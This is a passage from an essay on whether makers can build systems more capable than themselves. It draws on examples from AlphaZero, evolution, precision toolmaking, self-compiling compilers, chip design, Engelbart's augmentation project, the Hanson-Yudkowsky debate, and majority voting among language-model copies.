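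As a result, the programmers could no longer predict the machine's moves, although they had good reason to expect those moves to win. This answers Ashby's critic, because the designers put in a standard for good moves and a way of searching for them. However, the claim about typed-in moves holds only for equal thinking time, since a table that the team compiled at leisure could beat the same team playing with a chess clock.

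Deep Blue's designers gave it a lot of chess knowledge. Like Shannon's program, it scored positions with a formula, which the IBM team built with help from a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. The rest was mostly calculation, at up to about 200 million positions a second. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's creators, describes 480 chess chips, eight in each of 60 workstations. Hsu says the team succeeded by engineering and did not dig into the essence of human intelligence, although he adds that the search had "a lot of selective elements".

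In Ashby's terms, Deep Blue certainly beat its designers but less clearly outplayed them, because its evaluation of positions came largely from them or from Benjamin. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called it a fallacy to dismiss the machine because it searched "blindly". He compared denying that it really thought about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. His point is enough for the unaided claim, which concerns what a product can do. Showing that a product has better judgement than its makers needs a different kind of case.

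AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, supplied one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice about which positions are good. It learned in a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v.
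2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. These give a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The improved network then plays the next games.

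The adjustment in the last step reduces this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smaller when the network's first guess agrees with the search. The third discourages needlessly large values of the network's parameters, θ, and c sets how strongly. The second term provides much of the feedback because it trains the network to guess at once what the program had found by searching. For the same reason, Samuel's program had compared a first score with a score from looking ahead.

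AlphaZero's network began with random parameters. In nine hours it trained on 44 million games, which 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated. A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information, and all 44 million carry at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

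Part of that margin may have come from the conditions. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and had to spend exactly a minute on each move, although its developers had designed it to manage its own time. But AlphaZero also won a later match of 1,000 games, with 155 wins and 6 losses, when Stockfish had better hardware and the games used ordinary tournament timing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

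AlphaZero also had better judgement than Stockfish, in that it got more from each position it examined. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. This does not show that AlphaZero would beat a human master if both examined only 44 positions, since it still examined 4.8 million a minute. But nobody had supplied its judgement. Silver and colleagues found that during training it discovered and often played each of the 12 openings most common in human games, which people had taken centuries to develop.

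According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist had written rules of thumb good enough for Go, so programs had to learn that knowledge. The people who built strong Go programs could not have put in the judgement by hand because they did not know how to express it.

The objection that a maker must already have its product's abilities therefore fails for these games, even when the ability is judgement. AlphaZero also supports the aided claim, at least for chess. In 2017, Stockfish was the obvious tool for a team that wanted to find good chess moves, and AlphaZero beat it. A team of grandmasters using Stockfish for days on each move might still have played better than AlphaZero, but nobody ran that comparison.

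AlphaZero's makers supplied a good deal besides the rules. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board, used the typical number of legal moves to set how much the program explored, and started from an algorithm they had already developed for Go. These few design choices started the much larger process of selection that took place in training. AlphaZero did not improve the algorithm itself. Better networks produced better games for their successors to learn from, but later gains in rating took more training than early ones. AlphaZero is therefore a clear case of iterated improvement but not of recursive improvement.

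### A maker without foresight

Ashby saw "the closest formal similarity" between his machine and evolution by natural selection. Living things vary, and the variations that help them leave more descendants become more common. No one plans the variations or specifies the test that selects among them, yet the process has produced animals that can do mathematics.

Selection can produce abilities that extend far beyond the conditions that selected them. Human brains were selected for surviving and reproducing on Earth. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors ever had to deal with a vacuum. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and learn to do either.

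The enormous number of trials is not enough to explain all this. An estimated 10^44 organisms have ever lived. If each were an independent random design and selection kept only the best one, that choice would supply log₂ 10^44, or about 146 bits, of information. The human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, which would take about six billion bits to write out. Even if only a small fraction of the genome matters, 146 bits would specify very little of that fraction.

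Evolution could do much more because it builds on partial successes. An animal with slightly better eyes tends to leave more descendants, and the next variations start from those eyes, so small improvements accumulate over generations. When a combination of settings failed, the Homeostat tried another at random and kept nothing from near misses. Samuel's program and AlphaZero are closer to evolution in this respect, since both adjust what they already have.

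Evolution lacks foresight, so it can pass through a worse design on the way to a better one only if the worse design survives by chance. In giraffes, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, around a large artery and back up the neck, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the fish-like ancestors of land animals and lengthened gradually as necks did. An engineer would have rerouted it. Evolution is thus good evidence that a maker can produce something far more intelligent than itself, but poor evidence that this can happen quickly.

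### The cost of searching

The most serious problem for Ashby's argument is the time a search takes, and he spent half his paper on it. If an answer has n parts and each part can take any of k values, there are kⁿ combinations to search. With 1,000 parts and 100 values for each, there are 100^1000, or a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. Using a computer a trillion times faster would shorten the search only as much as removing 12 of those zeros.

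Ashby's chess example greatly overstates the problem. He imagined ten pieces on each side, each with six squares to move to, and counted as though all ten moved at once. That gives 6^10 possibilities for each turn and 6^40 for two turns by each side, which would take about 400 million billion years to check at a million a second. But in chess only one piece normally moves at a time, so each turn has 60 choices. Two turns by each side then give about 13 million sequences, which the same machine could check in 13 seconds. Searching complete games is still hopeless, because there are around 10^120 of them by Shannon's estimate. Every position is in principle a win for one side or a draw, but no machine can find out which by trying all the continuations from the start.

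Makers therefore need ways to avoid most of the search. In the best case, each test rules out half the remaining possibilities, so finding one among N takes only log₂ N tests, or about 20 for a million. Ashby listed several ways a search can get closer to this best case. If small changes to a design usually have small effects, a searcher can follow the improvements instead of trying everything, as aircraft designers do when they adjust a wing. Past experience can rule out whole groups of designs before any are tested. Some problems also split into parts that a searcher can solve separately.

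A searcher can also work on a model instead of the real thing. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated where an unknown planet must be if it was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune within months, while a telescope search of the sky without them might have taken a lifetime.

Ashby expected these shortcuts to work better in economics than in chess. Moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one, but he thought most natural systems change more smoothly. He warned that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain because it was so unlike the problems such a machine would eventually face.

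He was right that chess is unusual, but its unusual features turned out to help machines. The rules provide a perfect model of the game, so a computer can play at full speed without a board, and they give an exact result at the end. AlphaZero played more than 1,300 training games a second. Ashby wanted his amplifier to find a form of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. If each trial of a new arrangement took a year, testing as many arrangements as the Homeostat had available would take 300,000 years. A computer model of the economy would be faster, but the machine would select arrangements that worked in the model, and these might fail in the actual country.

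Wiener drew a similar contrast between noughts and crosses, for which a player can work out a complete theory, and chess, war and business, for which nobody has one. Chess can still be scored easily and exactly, unlike war and business. For most intellectual work, such as writing a history or planning a city, someone has to judge whether the result is good, and a search cannot be more reliable than that judgement.

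## The case from tools that make better tools

Checking a surface can be much easier than making it, and machinists have long used this to make tools more accurate than any they already owned. The earliest tools were rough stones, so precise machinery could not exist if no tool could make another more accurate than itself. The maker here is a craftsman with all his equipment, so these cases bear on the aided claim as well as the unaided one.

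### Flat surfaces from three rough plates

A surface plate is a slab, traditionally of cast iron, that is flat enough to test the flatness of other work. A machinist who has one can make another by smearing it with colour, pressing the new plate against it and scraping away the spots that pick up the colour. Making the first plate is harder because there is nothing flat to copy.

Rubbing two plates together with an abrasive wears down the high spots on both until they touch everywhere, but one plate may end up slightly hollow and the other bulging. Two surfaces that stay in full contact however they slide and turn must be parts of spheres with the same radius, and a plane is the special case in which that radius is infinite. Telescope makers use the same process to grind curved mirrors.

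A third plate removes the ambiguity. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which plates A, B and C bulge in the middle, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel, so all three pairs fit only if:

a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

If A fits both B and C, then b and c both equal −a. B and C can then fit each other only if −2a = 0, which makes all three plates flat.

Holtzapffel, in *Turning And Mechanical Manipulation*, a Victorian manual, turned this into a routine:

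1. The machinist fits A and B to each other, then fits C to A. C tests the result, because if it also fits B, all three are flat. It almost certainly won't.
2. The machinist alters A and C by equal amounts until they fit, and tests them against B.
3. The machinist alters B and C by equal amounts until they fit, and tests them against A. The three steps then repeat until every pair agrees.

B and C need to be scraped by equal amounts. Suppose A bulges by 4 hundredths of a millimetre, and B and C, both fitted to A, are hollow by 4. Placed face to face, B and C have a gap of 8 in the middle, which is easier to see because it is double the error in either one. Scraping 4 off the rim of each would make both flat, but scraping 8 off the rim of only one would leave it bulging by 4. It would then fit the other's hollow even though neither was flat. Nobody can scrape exactly equal amounts, so the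 work takes several rounds.

The equations cover only bulges and hollows. Three plates with the same slight twist, like the blades of one propeller, can fit each other in every pairing. Giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the twist, because high corners then meet high corners. A straight-edge laid along each diagonal also shows it. Holtzapffel told machinists to test the plates obliquely with a straight-edge before comparing them.

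Skilled scraping can bring a plate to within a few thousandths of a millimetre of flat. Optical workshops compare three glass flats in a similar way, using the interference of light to see the gaps, and can measure errors of tens of nanometres. No tool in the process has to be that flat, because the standard comes from geometry and the worker only has to see a gap or a smear of colour.

The process stops when the remaining errors are too small to detect. Holtzapffel warned that the work needs more care towards the end, because the plates can get worse without the maker noticing. He also advised locking away one finished plate as a standard, since copying a good plate is far easier than making three from scratch. The method therefore improves the plates repeatedly, but only up to a limit. A flat plate helps to make many other things, but it does little to help make a flatter one.

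### Screws better than the screw that guided them

A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal rod while a long guide screw moves the cutting tool along it, so the new thread copies the guide. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, traces the idea back to a drawing of 1483 and notes that the lathe the London engineer Henry Maudslay built around 1800 "can only transfer to the work whatever accuracy is built into it". As the sceptics would predict, such a lathe on its own copies the guide's errors and adds others from temperature changes and the bending of the metal.

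Maudslay got past this by changing how screws were copied. According to Holtzapffel, he turned the guide screw end for end and used different parts of it, so that its errors fell in different places. He also linked two guide screws with a bar whose midpoint moved the tool, so the tool followed their average. If the two screws' errors are unrelated and about the same size, averaging cuts the typical error by a factor of √2, or about 29%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that both screws share because they were copied from the same screw.

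A maker who has measured an error can remove it more directly. Maudslay made a brass screw about seven feet long that differed from its intended length by less than a sixteenth of an inch. Correcting it with gears would have required impractical wheels, such as one with 1,000 teeth and another with 999. Instead he used a lever with one arm ten times as long as the other. The long arm followed a slightly tilted bar as the tool travelled. To shift the tool by a sixteenth of an inch over the whole length, a worker only had to tilt the bar by five eighths of an inch, which is easy with ordinary tools.

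In 1810 Maudslay and a friend named Barton each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The screws matched exactly when laid side by side, and both men considered them perfect. The instrument maker Edward Troughton then examined them with a pair of powerful microscopes and found them full of errors. Two screws that match may share a fault, just as two plates that fit may both be curved. Troughton's test led both men to try again, and they eventually succeeded. The microscopes were of a kind made to read the scales of astronomical instruments, so the improvement in screws depended partly on progress in another trade.

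By the late nineteenth century the best screws guided machines that ruled diffraction gratings, plates with thousands of lines per inch that split light into its colours. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Screw* describes how to make such a screw. After cutting the thread on a lathe, the maker grinds it inside a long, rigid nut with emery and oil. The nut covers many turns of the thread at once, so it fits freely only where the thread is regular and wears away the irregular parts. The maker reverses the nut every ten minutes and continues for two weeks, with water around the screw to keep its temperature constant to within one degree.

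The article calls it "not difficult" to make a screw a yard long with errors of at most a thousandth of an inch. A machine built around a ground screw could mark a six-inch scale with errors of at most a hundred-thousandth of an inch. The article's rule was that "no workmanship is perfect; the design must make up for its imperfections", so the machine included adjustable guides to cancel the remaining errors in the screw and its mounting.

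These cases show that a product can be more exact than the tools that made it. They are weaker evidence that such improvements compound. A better screw helps people build better measuring instruments, which help them find errors in the next screw, but the remaining errors also become harder to remove. Displacing the lines of a grating by a millionth of an inch was enough to spoil the spectrum, and ruling a six-inch grating took four days and nights and seldom succeeded. Precision is also different from intellectual ability, so the case that makers can build systems more intellectually capable than themselves needs examples of tools that do some of the thinking.

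### Compilers that compile themselves

A processor can carry out only machine code, which consists of very simple numbered instructions. A compiler is a program that translates more readable code into machine code. Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that same language, which seems impossible, since at first there is nothing to translate it. They solve the problem in stages:

1. They write a small compiler in machine code, or in some existing language, that handles only a few features of the new language.
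2. They write a fuller compiler using only those features.
3. They run the small compiler on the fuller one. The output is a working compiler for the fuller language.
4. They rewrite the compiler using the new features, and repeat.

In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced an early example of a compiler written in the language it compiles, Lisp. They used an existing program that ran Lisp code slowly to compile it the first time. A small compiler can be used to build a fuller one without having the fuller one's abilities, because people write the new abilities. The earlier compiler saves them from writing in machine code.

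A compiler can also speed itself up. Suppose programmers add a method for producing faster code to its source code. The old compiler translates this source code into a new compiler, which produces fast programs but still runs slowly. Running the new compiler on its own source code gives a compiler that also runs fast. Compiling the same source code again with that version gives an identical program, so there is no further gain. GCC's developers build this widely used free compiler three times and compare the last two versions to check for mistakes.

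Compilers can inherit faults as guide screws do. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that someone could hide code in a compiler for breaking into a system, then delete that code from the compiler's source. The compiler would still insert the hidden code into every later version of itself. Reading the source would reveal nothing, much as laying two screws side by side revealed nothing to Maudslay and Barton.

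### Chips designed on earlier chips

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, about 90 million times as many. A person who placed one transistor a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 1.7 million years to place them all. Copying the repeated blocks that make up much of a chip would shorten the task somewhat, but even a large team could not place the remaining parts, connect them and check the timing of every signal by hand.

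Software running on existing chips does most of the work of designing new ones. Engineers use a specialised language to describe what a chip should do. One program converts the description into logic gates, and others place the gates, route the wires between them, simulate the result and prove that parts of the design are correct. The finished chips then run the software for the next design.

This supports the aided claim for chips, because each generation does work that its designers and their older computers could not have done in the same time. Most of the gain is in speed and scale. The example provides less evidence about judgement, since people still decide what the chip is for and write the rules that the software follows.

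AI has started to change this. Google's AlphaChip, which the company described in *Nature* in 2021, treats placing a chip's large blocks as a game and learns from earlier layouts. Google reported that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of its 2024 AI chip with wires about 6% shorter than its engineers had achieved. The chip designer Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested a version of the method in 2023 and found that older software often did as well or better. Google replied that their test left out the training on earlier chips. Both sides accept that the program can produce good layouts, but they disagree over the aided claim, that it beats the tools engineers already had.

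In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score them. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google adopted the change for a future AI chip. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a small processor in 12 hours. The layout was a demonstration and not ready to manufacture, because it used an academic model of a manufacturing process. But the agent carried out steps that had previously needed engineers to move the design from one program to the next.

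### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart wanted to do deliberately what the toolmakers had done piecemeal. His 1962 report treats a person and the person's aids as one system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Language covers the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Artefacts are physical objects, including those that handle symbols. Methodology is how the person organises the work, and training enables the person to use the other three.

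Long multiplication shows why Engelbart grouped language, methods and artefacts together. Nielsen (2015), in notes on Engelbart's report, gives the example of 721,269,127 × 422,599,421, which is hopeless for nearly anyone without aids but easy with paper and pencil. Paper and pencil would not help somebody who had never learned written numerals or the method for multiplying them. Engelbart thought that people solve large problems by breaking them into steps small enough for a human mind, and that language, methods and artefacts determine which steps are available. A small improvement in a basic step can therefore improve everything a person does with it. Nielsen suggests that a writing program that merely separates research notes from drafts may improve the whole process of writing a book.

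Engelbart proposed starting with computer programmers. A programmer can work alone on a realistic problem and has a simple test of whether the program works. Above all, his researchers would need to write programs themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would help them build the next one. He recommended giving four to six people the job of making themselves better at that same job. They should begin with quick, rough improvements instead of careful experiments, because real progress would be obvious. If they had nothing obvious to show after a year or so, they should turn to more scientific methods.

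Engelbart thought this could "spiral upwards indefinitely". Once it had been shown to work, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another adapted the results for everyone else. Outside users would receive one set of tools for solving problems and another for extending the first. He saw no reason not to expect gains comparable to those in travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"* (Sitaker, 2018) estimates that travel speed rose from roughly 8 to 300 metres per second, nearly fortyfold.

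Engelbart then led a team that built much of what he had described. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, linked documents and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of them.

### Why the plan did not run away

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in an online debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that asks investors to fund a set of tools for improving one another. It would keep its best improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could take over most industries. Hanson noted that tools often help improve each other in cycles, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, only three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth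 rate of the world economy for a long time.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to carrying out such a plan, although Engelbart never aimed to take over anything. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century early and in detail, and had led a skilled team for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson argued that the tools had not made the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI systems to do better.

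Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had raised people's output but barely raised the rate at which they could make better tools. He compared the tools to a compiler that makes itself 50% faster once and then stops improving. Suppose a word processor removes most of the effort of typing, and its inventor expects writers to become 20% more productive. If typing is only a tenth as much of the work as the inventor believed, the gain is 2%. Most of the work is finding good ideas and sentences, which happens in parts of the brain that a mouse or screen can't change.

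He also argued that a small team depends on progress made elsewhere. Engelbart's group needed other people's chips and electricity. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. In another of his examples, a 50% gain leads to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%. Together, these make the team about 67% more productive, but an outside world with a thousand times as many people would still have about 600 times the team's capacity.

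Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the gain mattered less than whether it led to further gains. This is the right distinction for the compounding claim, but his percentages were illustrations, and neither man had measured how much faster Engelbart's team could build tools. Their explanations also overlap, since in both a small group depends on a much larger one. They disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky thought a system that could take over the outside world's intellectual work would escape this dependence, and Hanson saw no good reason to expect such a system.

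The history of one device suggests a more ordinary explanation for the project's failure, that Engelbart kept a tool that worked poorly. His team used a small keyboard on which the typist pressed several keys at once, and he hoped for about 180 words a minute. According to Sitaker, anecdotal accounts put its speed at only about 50, while court stenographers regularly passed 180 on a different keyboard. Engelbart still used his own design into the 1980s. Improving tools requires giving up the ones that don't work, as Maudslay did after Troughton's test. Because the project had this weakness and also lost its funding, its failure is only modest evidence that improvements in tools can't compound.

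Another reply is that Engelbart's plan did succeed, but through society as a whole rather than his team. Programmers now work at screens, share code and use software to write more software, and chip designers need current processors to produce the next ones. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that computer mice "did take over the world", but broadly and slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth, with no group or country pulling far ahead. To show how much this process depends on the wider economy, he imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that the recipient could not use it to take over the world, because the factories that make its chips would not exist.

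Sitaker's experience suggests that the gains were also uneven. By his figures, his laptop in 2018 could multiply numbers about 250,000 times as fast as Stretch, a leading IBM computer of Engelbart's day. He could also answer a question about word frequencies in four minutes by writing a short program. But he still did most of his thinking with typed notes, pencil and paper, and he knew of no architect with the kind of assistant Engelbart had described. He was writing before language models could do much programming, so his verdict that the revolution was unfinished applies to the tools of that time.

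If the maker is society, computing has satisfied the aided claim many times, since each generation of tools helps to build the next. The compounding claim also depends on how much effort each advance takes. Chipmakers have needed many more researchers to keep improving chips at the same pace, so better tools may have offset the growing difficulty of the work without making the next advance easier.

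## The case from division of labour

People working together often make things that none of them could make alone. In this section, the maker is usually one member of a group, such as a worker or a single AI model, and the product is the group itself or what the group produces. If a team outperforms the person who assembled it, and no member is more capable than that person, then that person has built something more capable than they are alone.

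The classic example is the pin workshop in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about eighteen operations. In Econlib's excerpt, *Of the Division of Labor*, Smith describes ten poorly equipped men who shared these operations and made about 12 pounds of pins a day. At more than 4,000 pins to the pound, that is at least 48,000 pins, or 4,800 each. Working separately and without training in the trade, the same men could not have made 20 pins each in a day, and perhaps not even one (AdamSmithWorks, *Book I, Chapter 1*).

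By these figures, the workshop multiplied each man's output at least 240 times. Some of that gain came from training, because Smith was comparing practised specialists with beginners. The gain was also mostly in quantity. One person could have learned all eighteen operations, so the workshop doesn't show that a group can make something too complicated for any member to understand.

A better example is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. The machine has about 100,000 parts, according to Penn's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to study each part for one hour. Silicon Canals reports that ASML could not initially afford to make every component itself, so it concentrated on designing the complete machine and left many of the most specialised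 parts to other firms. By 2025 it had 5,100 suppliers.

Two German firms supply parts of ASML's chipmaking machine: Zeiss polishes the mirrors, and Trumpf builds the laser that makes droplets of tin emit light. An engineer at Zeiss needs to know what light will reach a mirror and how accurately the mirror must reflect it, but not how the laser works. ASML's designers know how the parts fit together, but not how to make most of them. Many people understand the machine in outline, but probably nobody could rebuild it from their own knowledge.

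### Splitting a problem into parts

Ashby thought that splitting a problem was perhaps the most powerful way to shorten a search. His paper on the intelligence amplifier, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, uses the example of an answer with 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible values. Testing every combination would take 100^1000 trials, but a searcher who can test each part separately needs at most 100 per part, or 100,000 in all. At one trial a second, that takes a little over a day.

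The saving shrinks quickly if the parts affect one another. Suppose n parts with k values each come in groups of g, and the searcher has to test each group as a whole. The number of trials is then:

(n/g) × k^g

With Ashby's numbers, groups of two require 5 million trials, which take 58 days at one per second. Groups of four require 25 billion trials, which take nearly 800 years. Most of the benefit of dividing work therefore depends on finding parts that hardly interact, and hiring more people can't make up for dividing it badly.

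Ashby called a system "reducible" if some of its parts do not depend on the others. In the best case, no part affects any other. In a weaker case, part P affects part Q but Q does not affect P, so a searcher can settle P first and then look for a Q that suits it. For example, a builder can position the walls before choosing the radiators, as long as no radiator forces a wall to move.

Ashby had some reason to think that useful problems can often be broken into separate parts. Shannon had calculated that a telephone-style circuit would need an extremely high number of switches to carry out any possible function of its inputs. The functions that engineers wanted needed far fewer, because their inputs fell into separate groups. Ashby expected social and economic problems to break up in a similar way, at least for limited periods, but he admitted that nobody had properly investigated this.

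### Reliable work from unreliable workers

Splitting a long task into steps also gives it more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and every step has to be right, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

Now suppose five workers do each step independently and the group accepts the majority answer. Even if all the wrong answers agree with one another, the majority is wrong only when at least three workers fail. The probability of that is:

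10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

Over 1,000 steps, this adds up to about a 1% chance of failure. By doing five times the work, the group raises the chance of finishing correctly from almost nothing to about 99%, although no member has improved.

This calculation assumes that somebody counts the votes without error. Von Neumann considered the harder case in lectures he gave in 1952, on how to build a reliable machine entirely from unreliable parts. Suppose three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability η, and the device that takes their majority itself fails with probability ε. The probability that its output is wrong is:

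η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If η is 10% and ε is 1%, one round of voting cuts the error to 3.7% and a second cuts it to 1.4%. Further rounds can't bring it below 1%, because the last device always adds its own failures. If the devices fail more than one time in six, repeated voting makes things worse until the signal is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann solved this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and taking the value that most of the wires carry, so that no single device decides the result. This requires a huge number of extra parts.

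Language models have the same problem with long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. The leading models of the time usually solved it with five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. The experiment used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

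Each call to a model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), because long answers were more often wrong.

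If the model is right with probability p and the wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model was wrong roughly once in 1,000 short answers. With k = 3, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion, so a million moves should all be right about 99.9% of the time. The lead a group needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks are practical too. In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, completed the puzzle without an error.

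The group did something that one copy of the model could not do by writing out the moves itself. The result is weaker evidence for the aided claim, because a program of a few lines also solves the puzzle, and the same model could probably have written one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve the puzzle. They say they chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan over a very long series of moves, and they supplied the plan themselves.

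### Combining weak judges

Voting works less well when the workers are barely better than chance. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that learns to answer yes-or-no questions only slightly better than a coin toss could always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it could, using a technique that became known as boosting.

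Schapire's construction trains three learners on different examples:

1. The first learns from ordinary examples.
2. The second learns from a selection on which the first is right exactly half the time, so it has to pick up something that the first missed.
3. The third learns only from examples on which the other two disagree.

The three learners then vote. If each has an error rate of at most α on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3α² − 2α³. Three independent voters would do exactly as well, but Schapire's method produces a similar benefit without assuming independence, by choosing what each learner studies.

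A group of three can then serve as one member of a larger group. Starting from learners that are wrong 40% of the time, the bound on the error rate falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 3% and 0.2% over six rounds. The final vote combines 3⁶, or 729, learners. The proof assumes that the basic method beats chance on every selection of examples, including the hard ones left over from earlier rounds, and that the training examples come with correct answers. Under these conditions, it shows that a group's judgement can be much better than its members'.

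A language model can combine many people's judgement without a vote. In an early demonstration, *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in records of games from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on the weakest players was therefore rated about 500 above the best of them, and would be expected to take more than 90% of the points in a match against a player of that strength.

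The explanation depends on how a model chooses from its predictions. Suppose that in some position each player finds the good move 40% of the time and makes each of ten bad moves 6% of the time. A model that copies these proportions will also find the good move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, such copying can never beat the best player in the data. But a setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most common move, which here is the good one, so its choice amounts to a majority vote among the players.

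Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder. The third model did not outperform the 1500-rated players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less and suggested that their mistakes were too similar to cancel out.

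*Transcendence* states in its conclusion that it gives no evidence of ideas a human expert could not have had. The model played better than each of the players it learned from, but those players might have done equally well by voting on every move. The model is like Hume's ship, which was beyond what its carpenter could have designed alone but not beyond the combined knowledge of his trade.

Researchers later looked for ways a model could go further. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated experts' statements about an invented world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The correct answer can be the most common one even when most experts are wrong, because their wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

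A model can also learn, in effect, which experts to believe if they write more often about what they know. Finally, it might combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both might work out the founder's birthplace from the company's name, which neither expert could do. This would go beyond voting, because the answer appears nowhere in the training data. Abreu and colleagues found that all three routes require sufficiently varied experts.

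### When the mistakes agree

All the voting results depend on voters making different mistakes. If every copy of a model makes the same mistake on one step in 1,000, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of success, even with a million votes per step. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts also often share misconceptions about a subject, in which case a larger crowd only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

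The million-step run came close to this problem. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps before they discarded long and badly formatted answers. Discarding them removed much of the excess, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The moves in this puzzle are also unusually alike. In a more varied task, a single step that the model consistently gets wrong would spoil the result, and voting would not detect the error.

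### Reasoning in pieces

Towers of Hanoi is easy to divide because the next worker needs to know only the position of the disks. Researchers have also tested whether harder reasoning can be split among people who each see only a small part of the problem.

In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes and then handed over the notes and code to somebody new. One person alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay teams spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some later players spent most of their ten minutes reading what the others had written. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody had time to find. The volunteers had little practice and many puzzles received only a few turns, so better-organised teams might do much better. Players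 made the most progress when somebody before them had left a small, self-contained task.

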